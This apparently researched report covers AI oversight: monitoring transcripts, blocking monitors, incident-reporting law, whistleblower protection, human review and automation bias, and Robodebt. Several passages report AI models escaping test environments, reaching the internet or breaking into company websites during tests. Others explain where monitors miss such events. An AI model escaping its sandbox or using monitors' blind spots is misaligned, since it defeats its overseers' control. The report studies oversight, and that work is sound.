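|---|---|---|---|
| First check only | About 100,100 | 99 | 1 |
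| Second check lets through 1% of false alarms | About 1,090 | 89 | 11 |
| Second check lets through 10% of false alarms | About 10,090 | 89 | 11 |

With the better version of the second check, the review takes about 90 hours, and one alarm in 12 is real. But that version may be hard to build. The harmless conversations that reach the second check are those the first check flagged as dangerous, such as a novelist's questions about poison, so the second is likely to flag them too.

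The second check also discards ten dangerous conversations that the first had caught. The company could look for them by sampling the discarded alarms, but even the better version discards about 99,000. A random sample of 1,000 would have only about a 10% chance of including any of the ten.

After finding the fourth break-in, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Reading those at five minutes each would have taken people more than 400 years of working time, so Anthropic had Claude review them instead. Claude found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

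This is reassuring only if Claude rarely overlooks such incidents, and finding four out of four is weak evidence of that. A reviewer that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew about these four before it ran the search.

### Monitors that can stop an action

Searching old transcripts happens too late to prevent the incidents it finds. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a faster system for tests. When a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) detects that a model is trying to escape its test environment or has unexpectedly reached the internet, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The system therefore controls the model as well as monitoring it. In an internal test, a false alarm only interrupts a task, so the company can tolerate many of them, but a hospital couldn't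 let a monitor shut down its triage tool so freely.

Anthropic checked how its monitors would have handled the three break-ins it had disclosed in July. Its live blocking monitors caught such behaviour reliably, but a newer set, which read transcripts afterwards, would have missed the incident that worried the company most.

Developers are also building monitors that examine a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team can increasingly translate this activity into text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on this work, but the team does not think they are reliable enough yet to be a primary line of defence. They could still be useful as a backup if they catch cases that other monitors miss.

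Most monitors in ordinary businesses only put a number on a dashboard, and somebody has to decide what it means. Alsayed (2026), in *Operational AI Deployment Assurance*, argues that monitoring output often stays "informational", with no set rule for when to restrict a system, reassess it or put it back into use. Alsayed works for a firm that sells AI assurance and so benefits if companies agree. But the hospital committee that asked for three more months of data had this problem. If it had decided in advance that two missed emergencies in a month meant suspending the tool, the developer would have found it much harder to argue that four cases proved little.

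### Monitoring a capability instead of a task

Hospitals increasingly use one language model for many jobs, each with its own records and manager. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) argues that hospitals should monitor the model's shared capabilities, such as summarising, translating and classifying, rather than monitor each job separately.

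Their argument starts with how medical AI used to work. Developers trained a model for one task, such as predicting sepsis, on records from a particular group of patients. The model became less accurate as the hospital's patients changed, so it made sense to monitor each model for that decline. A general language model never had a training population for the hospital's task. Its performance varies with the prompt, the setting and changes in medical knowledge, and a weakness in summarising can appear wherever staff use the model to summarise.

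Kellogg and colleagues imagine a hospital that uses a model for three jobs: summarising hospital stays, drafting notes from conversations with patients, and writing discharge instructions. In each job, the model occasionally leaves out information, but too rarely for that job's manager to see a pattern. When the hospital pools the errors, it finds that they occur when the input is too long. It then shortens the input for all three jobs.

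Pooling helps distinguish a real increase from chance. Suppose each of three jobs in a hospital normally has four serious omissions a month, and this month each has seven. Chance alone would produce seven or more in a single job about 11% of the time, so no manager has much reason to worry. But the hospital expects 12 across the three jobs, and chance would produce a total of 21 or more only about 1% of the time.

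But pooling can also hide a fault. If discharge instructions have 11 omissions and the other two jobs have their usual four each, the manager of discharge instructions should be alarmed, because chance would produce 11 or more only about 0.3% of the time. The pooled total is 19, and chance would produce 19 or more nearly 4% of the time. A hospital with the resources should look at both sets of figures. Kellogg and colleagues expect that very high-risk uses will still need their own monitoring.

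Kellogg and colleagues propose two levels of review. Another language model would screen outputs frequently and cheaply, and people would examine the cases it flags. The screening model would also need checking, separately for each thing it judges. Staff who build private tools from a prompt may never tell the hospital, so those tools would go unmonitored. A hospital that finds a serious fault may not be able to switch the model off if its staff are out of practice at doing the work without it, so Kellogg and colleagues want professionals to perform important tasks regularly without AI.

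The proposal is still mostly a plan. Nobody has settled the list of capabilities or the error rates that should trigger action, and people still have to check many of the measurements. Kellogg and colleagues hope that hospitals using the same model will share their findings. Sharing would help most with faults too rare for any one hospital to notice, but hospitals would first have to log their use of AI in the same way.

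### What reports on medical devices miss

Medicine has the longest record of mandatory incident reporting that covers AI. In the United States, a medical device manufacturer generally has 30 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could cause one if it happened again. The FDA publishes most of these reports in a database.

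Boris Babic and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined incident reports on AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2010 to 2023. They found 943 reports for 823 devices, and nearly all the reports concerned a handful of devices. They concluded that the reporting system is inadequate for judging whether AI devices are safe and effective. It suits equipment that breaks, but an AI device can work as designed and still give worse answers because its patients differ from those in its training data.

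The reports that do exist are often hard to use. Jessica Handley and colleagues (2024) read 429 reports on AI devices and judged that AI might have contributed to the problem in 108 of them, while another 148 contained too little information to tell. David Lyell and colleagues (2023) studied 266 events and traced 82% of them mainly to the data going into the device, such as a poor image. Only 7% involved mistakes in how people used the device, but those were about four times as likely to harm someone. A reviewer who examined only the software would have missed many of these data and user errors.

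When an AI misses a tumour on a scan, it shows no sign of having failed. The radiologist who agreed with it has no reason to file a report, and if another doctor finds the tumour a year later, few people will think to check the software's role. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but not malfunctions, and individual doctors have no duty to report.

The database also doesn't record how often people use each device. Ten reports could come from 1,000 uses or from ten million, so readers can't tell from report counts whether one product is more dangerous than another. A manufacturer that searches hard for faults and reports them may look worse than one that doesn't.

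### Duties to report, and who decides what counts

Laws on frontier models now also require some reports. The main duties in California, New York and the European Union differ in what they cover and how quickly a company must act.

| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | "Critical safety incidents" involving frontier models | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
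| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents at developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | 72 hours |
| EU rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days |
| EU rules for high-risk systems, once the postponed requirements start | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental rights law | Usually 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the most widespread cases |

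California defines a reportable incident narrowly. The definition covers loss of control over a model, or theft of its trained parameters, if either causes death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single event. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

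The false murder tip falls well short of this definition. The four break-ins probably do too, since there were no known injuries and Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to hide what it had done. The EU's voluntary code fits the break-ins better because it includes serious cybersecurity breaches, with a five-day limit for reporting them.

The developer usually decides first whether an event meets the definition, because nobody else knows about it, and it can take its time deciding. These deadlines generally run from when the company learns of an event, not from when it happens. If the Philadelphia tip had somehow qualified in both states, and New York's law had already been in force, Anthropic would have had until 1 October to report it there and until 13 October in California. It told the police between those dates. The 72 days before it noticed would not have counted towards either deadline,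 so a company that monitors badly can comply more easily than one that monitors well. Requiring companies to search their logs at set intervals would remove some of that advantage.

Where the law requires no report, disclosure depends on the company and sometimes on journalists. Bot Mutiny recounts that Google's Gemini guessed its way into three real companies' websites during a test in May, which Google disclosed only after the Wall Street Journal approached it. By contrast, OpenAI published six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour in its models in September, according to Fortune. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a former head of the US government's AI testing centre, called it encouraging that Anthropic had disclosed its latest cases voluntarily, but said this "just underscores the need" for independent verification.

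### Sorting the reports

In California, reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which must also give the public a way to report incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind the law. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to manage risks and disclose their evidence, and public bodies then check what they say. The law is also meant to give legislators facts on which to base later rules.

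The Carnegie report says California still has choices to make, including how the office should decide which reports need attention first. It also says the state must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. One of the report's authors has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, and another has joined Anthropic.

A state agency faces a similar problem with false alarms. Under a narrow definition of an incident, it may get a few reports a year, most of them about events already in the news. If developers had to report every flagged action by an AI agent, the agency would get more reports than its staff could review. It could ask for brief notices of urgent cases within a day or two, full accounts later, and near misses in regular batches that staff can search for patterns.

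US aviation has collected reports of near misses this way since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send about 100,000 confidential reports a year to a system run by NASA, which has no power to punish them. Analysts remove the names and look for recurring hazards. The aviation regulator usually waives penalties for accidental violations that people report promptly. A similar system for AI could collect cases like the Philadelphia tip without treating each one as a scandal. Reports would be harder to keep anonymous, though, because there are only a few frontier developers, compared with thousands of pilots.

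Pooling reports would also help the agency see faults that no single company can. If three developers each report one escape from a test environment, each may consider it a local mistake, but an analyst with all three reports may find that the developers used the same faulty test software. All four of Anthropic's break-ins happened in tests from one partner, which other developers might also have hired.

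Public databases can help track AI incidents, but their counts depend partly on what companies disclose. The OECD runs one that uses AI to summarise and classify incidents. Its entry of 1 September, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), gives the number of affected organisations as three. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident eight days later.

There is little official data for comparison. California keeps individual reports confidential, and its first anonymised summary is not due until 2027. Even then, a low number of reports could mean that there were few incidents, that companies missed them, or that most fell outside the definition.

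### Protection for staff who report

An employee may know about an incident that the company has missed or decided not to report. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who warn the state attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with power to investigate. The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who used it monthly updates, and pass the reports to directors and officers every quarter.

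This protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees, such as a salesperson who overhears something alarming, must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking. SB 53's list of people an employee may warn does not include outside auditors, so the law would not clearly protect conversations with METR like those at issue in OpenAI's dismissals.

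The narrow definition of an incident also matters for whistleblowers. Suppose an engineer had found the false murder tip in July, a manager had decided to tell nobody, and the engineer had then told the attorney general. The engineer could not have counted on SB 53's protection, because the tip posed no catastrophic risk and keeping quiet about it would not have broken that law.

The European Union protects more people. Its whistleblower rules, which have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, apply to contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. If someone reports to an authority and the authority takes no appropriate action within the time limit, normally three months, they can go public and remain protected. The Commission's AI Office also accepts anonymous reports online. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so staff there depend on the state's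 general labour law.

Contractors often do the work where incidents first appear, such as building tests or reading flagged conversations. The misconfigured tests behind Anthropic's four break-ins came from an outside partner. If one of that partner's engineers had noticed the open connection in January and warned California's attorney general, SB 53 would not have protected the engineer, because it covers only employees of frontier developers.

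## People who review individual AI decisions

Companies and agencies file incident reports after harm or a near miss. To prevent harm, lawmakers most often rely on a person who must approve an AI system's output, or can overturn it, before anyone acts on it. For example, a loan officer confirms a recommended refusal, or a nurse changes a triage rating. Physicians in Utah can likewise change the acne AI's output for its first 100 patients. This is a form of control as well as oversight, because the reviewer can stop a bad decision.

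### What the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is one of the most detailed rules of this kind. The European Commission's current text requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output in any particular case, and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

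For some systems that identify people by their faces or other bodily features, two reviewers must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. The law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Article 26 covers the deployer, such as a bank that uses AI to assess loans. The bank must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend the system if it has reason to think that normal use poses a risk to health, safety or basic rights. It must also tell applicants that it uses the system to make decisions about them. The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027.

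Appointing someone is not enough if that person can't change the result. Bauer notes that the Commission's draft guidelines apply the same principle to classification, so adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk class if that person cannot in fact overturn its output. But inspectors will find this hard to enforce, because it is much easier to check whether a bank appointed and trained a reviewer than whether that reviewer would catch a mistake.

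Suppose the bank's AI recommends refusing a loan because it has confused the applicant with a bankrupt person of the same name. The loan officer can correct the mistake only under certain conditions, some of which the two articles cover better than others.

| What the loan officer needs | What Articles 14 and 26 require | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| A way to notice the mistake | A system whose limits and output the officer can understand | How many mistakes officers must catch |
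| Enough time | "Necessary support" | How many cases each officer gets |
| Evidence besides the AI's output | Nothing explicit | Whether the officer sees the applicant's own documents |
| Authority to disagree | Authority, and the ability to override the output | Who else must agree to an override |
| No penalty for disagreeing | Nothing explicit | Whether targets reward quick agreement |

The last condition is easy to break by accident. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that overriding the AI carry "no career cost under a throughput metric". A bank that pays reviewers bonuses for the number of files they close breaks this rule even if no manager discourages overrides, because agreeing with the AI takes one click, while overriding it takes a phone call and a written explanation.

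### Minutes per case

Anyone with the staffing figures can check whether reviewers have enough time by dividing their total working time by the number of cases. Two loan officers who each work seven hours a day and share 840 daily recommendations have an average of one minute per case. In that minute they have to open the file, read it, decide and record the decision.

People usually need longer than that to form their own judgement. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians diagnosed patients from written cases. They averaged 565 seconds per case with ordinary reference material and 519 seconds when they could also use a language model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If a loan file also takes about nine minutes, the two officers can properly review 93 of the 840 cases, and the bank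 would need 18 officers to review them all.

A careful review can take nearly as long as doing the job without AI, so an employer that bought AI to save labour has a reason to keep reviews short. But some tasks are naturally quick. *Sharper Screening* reports that radiologists averaged about 30 seconds per mammogram, with or without AI. A single legal minimum review time would therefore make little sense, but regulators could ask every deployer how much time its reviewers get for each decision and how it knows that this is enough.

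An employer can also send reviewers only some of the cases, such as those where the AI is least confident. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), an exploratory study of AI in public services, points out that oversight then depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers, however competent they are. If the bank's AI is confident that it has identified the bankrupt person correctly, the loan officer may never see the file.

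### Reviewers who accept wrong advice

Reviewers can miss an error even when they have time to look for it. In a well-known 2023 experiment, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. A supposed AI suggested a rating for each scan. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the AI, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

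The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Moderately experienced radiologists rated 81% and 25% correctly. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

These percentages are a poor guide to what happens in a clinic. As *Augmentation or erosion?* notes, the AI was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to what they believe is an AI's advice. A real product that got 12 of 40 scans wrong would probably not stay in use for long. The experiment also compared different scans, some of which may have been harder than others.

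A newer experiment, reported in *Automation bias in action* by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, avoids most of these problems. Ten readers from the British health service's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read scans from 60 cases without AI, then read the same scans six weeks later with a commercial AI. An eye-tracker recorded where they looked.

When the AI missed a cancer, readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Eye-tracking showed that they also looked at the cancers less often and for less time, which suggests that sensitivity fell because readers paid less attention to areas the AI had not marked. Ten readers are too few to establish the exact size of the drop.

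Experts may be better at resisting an AI's false alarms than at catching its misses. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a study of nine readers and 20 brain scans in which the AI sometimes marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel) that was not there. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the falsely marked scans as clearly normal without AI, but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as normal both with and without AI. An expert can examine a marked spot and reject it, but has no spot to examine when the AI misses something. That would explain why 14 years of experience did not protect the British readers, although both studies are small.

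The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes make people trust wrong recommendations more, though developers often hope explanations will help reviewers find errors. It also reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check. A loan officer checking whether an applicant is the person named in a bankruptcy record would probably gain more from seeing both dates of birth than from reading the AI's explanation for matching them.

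### Reviewers who reject good advice

Reviewers who often disagree with an AI are not necessarily good at catching its mistakes. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant made 12 consecutive choices between two applicants for a job or a loan.

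The applicants were real people who, in an earlier stage, had added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a small loan to repay. Participants earned more if they hired someone who was good at sums or lent to someone who repaid a lot.

One group of participants decided without AI. A second group received advice from a "generic" AI, which took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and Germans. A third received advice from a "fair" AI, which ignored both. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

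The participants did not follow either AI closely. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. But they were as likely to follow the generic AI, which discriminated, as the fair one. Participants without AI favoured women, while those with the generic AI discriminated against women. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

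The participants often overrode the AI, but their overrides did not remove its discrimination. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this behavior as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow an algorithm, rather than automation bias. Most participants would have earned more money by following either AI every time.

The payments make the result harder to interpret. The generic AI predicted performance more accurately than the fair one (about 92% against 85%), so participants had a financial reason to accept its discrimination. But real recruiters can face the same incentive. In interviews afterwards, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also said they lacked feedback on whether decisions had turned out well and wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI.

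Physicians can also fail to use good advice from AI. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians with a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those without one. The model on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians who had the model must have ignored much of what it could offer or not known how to ask for it.

### Breast screening in Sweden

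People working with AI can also do better than people alone. The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard breast screening or screening with AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

In standard screening, two radiologists read each scan. In the AI group, software estimated the risk of cancer in each scan and sent the scan to one or two radiologists. The software also helped them find suspicious areas.

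Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got a correct all-clear. Earlier results from the trial showed that radiologists in the AI group had 44% less reading to do, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. Doctors later found cancers that screening had missed, within about two years, in 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 per 1,000 in the standard group, a difference that could be due to chance.

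The two mammography experiments on automation bias tested what happens when an AI gives a radiologist a wrong answer. The MASAI trial measured how radiologists and the AI performed together across all women, including the many for whom the AI was right. In MASAI, the AI also determined how much human attention each scan received, so radiologists could spend less time on scans that were probably normal, though at least one radiologist still read every scan.

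People can show automation bias and still get better overall results with AI. Suppose radiologists working alone find 74 of 100 cancers. With AI, they find 90% of the cancers it marks but only 39% of those it misses. If the AI marks 85 of the 100 cancers, the radiologists find about 82. If it marks only 60, they find about 70, fewer than they would alone. The break-even point is about 69 marked cancers.

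Even the better AI leaves women whose cancers it misses worse off than they would have been without it. A hospital that looks only at its total will not notice this. To check, it could ask radiologists to read a sample of scans without AI, then compare the cancers they find with those the AI marked.

### Who takes the blame

Ben Green, who studies technology policy at the University of Michigan, argues that rules requiring human review can make matters worse. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 such policies. According to Green, people generally can't do what the policies expect, because they are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong and often override it in biased ways. The policies still reassure the public, which makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed or controversial algorithms. When an algorithm does harm,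 the agency that chose it and the company that sold it can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error.

In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. The safety driver was looking at a phone. Federal investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

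The driver was clearly at fault, but Uber had assigned one person to watch a car that nearly always drove itself. Gaube and colleagues note that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring, and warn that organisations can turn individual overseers into scapegoats.

Before an agency could use an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using the algorithm for the decision in question and to show evidence that the planned human review works. The agency therefore could not cite a reviewer as a safeguard without testing what the reviewer catches. The public would then have a chance to examine and approve the agency's plan.

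The experiments support Green's claim that reviewers are unreliable, but they do not show that reviewers are useless. The British readers found 39% of the cancers that the AI had missed, and screening by the AI alone would have found none of them. Green's claim that human review makes bad algorithms easier to adopt is harder to test, because we rarely know whether an agency would have rejected an algorithm if it could not have promised human review.

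### Designing review that works

Gaube and colleagues agree with Green that overseers can create an illusion of control, but they think careful design can make review effective. Reviewers need the right information, skill and authority, and they must be willing to act. Much of this depends on the employer, since a loan officer, for example, cannot give themselves more time or a better screen.

Gaube and colleagues also provide a template for organisations to record who oversees what, which signals they see and what they may do. When they applied it to a hiring system, they found that responsibility could become unclear between the two people appointed to oversee the system. The AI Act's two-person rule for identification systems could have the same problem. If each reviewer assumes that the other will check carefully, requiring two reviewers may be little safer than requiring one.

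A reviewer's corrections should also reach people who can fix the system. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, a radiologist overrides a wrong AI output, and the clinical lead suspends the AI for the affected conditions and reports the problem to the vendor. If the radiologist corrects only that report, later patients depend on other radiologists noticing the same error.

Manheim and Homewood accept that human approval can be an effective control, but they want anyone who relies on it to make a substantive case that it works. Planting errors is one way to get the evidence. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training reviewers on cases known to be wrong, and the bank could mix a few such cases into each month's ordinary work. Airports do something similar by inserting images of fake weapons into luggage scans. If the loan officers catch six of 20 planted errors,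 the bank learns, without harming an applicant, that it needs another safeguard.

Testing would have to continue, because reviewers can lose skills they no longer practise. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Poland who used AI to find growths (adenomas) during bowel examinations. Before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28% of patients. Afterwards, they found one in 22% of patients examined without AI. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop.

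Most of the evidence on reviewers comes from settings simpler than real work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that empirical studies mostly use artificial checking tasks, while much of the other research is conceptual. The MASAI trial, which included 106,000 people, is a rare exception, but few employers could run a trial that large.

Reviewing single outputs also works badly for AI agents, which carry out long series of actions with little supervision. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic let Claude run a small office shop for a month. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to employees who asked, and the shop lost money. A manager who approved each sale might have accepted every discount as a reasonable way to keep a customer, and noticed the problem only in the monthly accounts. Gardhouse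 and colleagues consider the AI Act's oversight rules ill-suited to systems designed to work largely without people.

### The strike on a school in Minab

The AI Act does not cover military systems, but people who defend the use of AI in war also cite human approval as a safeguard. The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled military system made by the software company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attribute that strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

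Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time of the strike. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision. He also said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

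A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds, so careful review would have needed many people or a lot of preparation. Fifty teams working at once could have spent 72 minutes on each target, and planners may have approved some of the targets before the war began. The pace therefore doesn't show how long anyone took to approve the strike on the school.

More time might not have helped if the intelligence was out of date. A reviewer who has only the old record that the software used has nothing to check it against. A recent photograph of the site might have shown that it was a school. If the reports of ignored warnings are right, someone already had reason to doubt the intelligence or how the military was using it, but the warnings did not change the decision.

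The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. The public accounts do not establish whether Maven proposed the school as a target, whether Claude contributed to the choice, or what the person who approved the strike saw beforehand. Amodei's statement about human decisions does not settle these questions, because a person can make the final decision based only on an outdated record.

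## Complaints, appeals and lawsuits after harm

When a reviewer approves a wrong decision, or nobody reviews it, the next person who can object is usually the one it harms. Someone refused a loan because the bank's AI confused them with a bankrupt namesake can complain to the bank, which may ask another employee to look again. If that fails, they can go to an ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints and recommends remedies. People can often appeal government decisions to a tribunal, which can replace the decision with its own. A court can order compensation and sometimes a change in how the organisation treats everyone else.

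To succeed, the applicant first has to suspect that software played a part, and a letter that cites "our lending criteria" doesn't indicate that. They also need evidence, which the bank holds. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* argues that nobody can meaningfully contest an official action without understanding it and knowing who is responsible. It proposes that US agencies keep a dossier on the purpose, testing and versions of each AI system they use in administrative action. The applicant also needs time and money, and a lawyer can easily cost more than the amount in dispute.

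Suppose half the people who receive a wrong decision suspect a mistake, a fifth of those can get the evidence, and a fifth of those can afford to bring a case. Then only 20 of every 1,000 wrong decisions reach a tribunal, which could easily mistake them for isolated errors.

### How Robodebt produced debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients. It used simple automation rather than AI, and its main calculation was a division.

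Australian law bases many welfare payments on what a person actually earns in each fortnight. The tax office had income figures from employers that often covered a whole year. From 2015, the Department of Human Services compared those figures with what recipients had declared and asked recipients to explain any difference. If they didn't reply, couldn't explain it or confirmed the employer's total, the department spread that total evenly over the period the employer had given.

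Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, loses the job, and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights while earning nothing. The student owes the department nothing, but averaging the A$13,000 over 26 fortnights gives A$500 a fortnight, so the student appears to have hidden income the whole time they were on benefits. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight (a simplified rule), the calculation gives an overpayment of A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 over the 13 fortnights. The department could then add a 10% penalty.

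The department had reason to expect such errors. Its own 2014 analysis found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amount calculated by hand, according to a summary of the later public inquiry released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

The inquiry's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes how the scheme shifted the job of providing proof to recipients. Officers had previously reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, asking employers for details where necessary. From September 2016, the department sent 20,000 notices a week. It left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. Some recipients had to account for wages from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months.

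The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. It had budgeted for savings of A$4.77 billion, but the scheme cost about A$565 million more than it saved.

### Thirty-two months of warnings

| Date | Warning or finding | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law, advise that averaging may not be consistent with it | Officials leave averaging out of the proposal that goes to Cabinet |
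| 8 March 2017 | A tribunal rules that averaging can't prove a debt | The Department of Human Services does not appeal, and keeps averaging |
| April 2017 | The Ombudsman reports technical problems but accepts the scheme's rules | Ministers cite the report as proof that the scheme is legal |
| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice says averaging is not permissible | Nobody finalises the advice or acts on it |
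| 24 September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, says averaging alone can't establish a debt | The responsible minister learns of the advice five weeks later |
| 19 November 2019 | | The minister announces an end to debts based solely on averaging |

The government kept relying on averaging for 32 months after the March 2017 ruling and did not close the scheme until 30 June 2020.

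Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, made the ruling. Tribunal members had already set aside some averaged debts, but Carney found averaging itself unlawful and told the department to recalculate the debt from fortnightly salary records. In The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, Carney recalls thinking it was "a simple issue". The department's lawyers apparently agreed, since they found no grounds for an appeal.

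But the ruling decided only one person's debt, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. The department could correct that debt and carry on with everyone else's. It defended this by pointing out that not all tribunal members agreed with Carney, though an appeal could have settled the question. When another member ruled against averaging in 2018, a government lawyer noted that an appeal would make the issue of illegality public. The official in charge of welfare payment appeals later admitted never having read Carney's ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

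The Commonwealth Ombudsman was better placed to stop the scheme because it was investigating the whole scheme rather than one debt. Officials at the Department of Social Services first withheld the 2014 legal advice. When the Ombudsman pressed for it, they handed it over but falsely said that the process had since changed. They also supplied newer advice in favour of averaging, which cited no statute or case to support its central claim. The Ombudsman could have questioned this advice, but decided not to raise doubts about legality in its report. The investigation left recipients worse off in one respect, because ministers could now answer critics by citing an independent body.

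The Ombudsman returned to the question of legality in a draft report in 2019. The head of the Department of Human Services objected that the legal position was "not uncertain", and the Ombudsman removed the section.

In 2023, the public inquiry made findings against individual officials and referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission. The commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman, and another by misleading colleagues who were preparing the proposal for Cabinet. It cleared the other four. It did not refer the two to prosecutors, partly because criminal courts could not hear key admissions they had made to the commission.

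### The case that ended it

In February 2019, Madeleine Masterton asked the Federal Court to review the debt against her. Government lawyers advised that averaging could not prove she owed it. The department recalculated the debt as nil, hoping to end the case without conceding this or letting the court rule on it. Any organisation that faces thousands of similar claims has the same incentive, since cancelling one debt costs far less than losing the right to collect the rest.

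Deanna Amato brought a second case in June. The government again tried to avoid a ruling, but after the Solicitor-General's advice its lawyers concluded it had no arguable defence. The government settled, and the court declared that averaged income information could not establish a debt. Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, had backed both women. Without that support, neither would have had much reason to pay lawyers to continue once the government offered to drop her debt.

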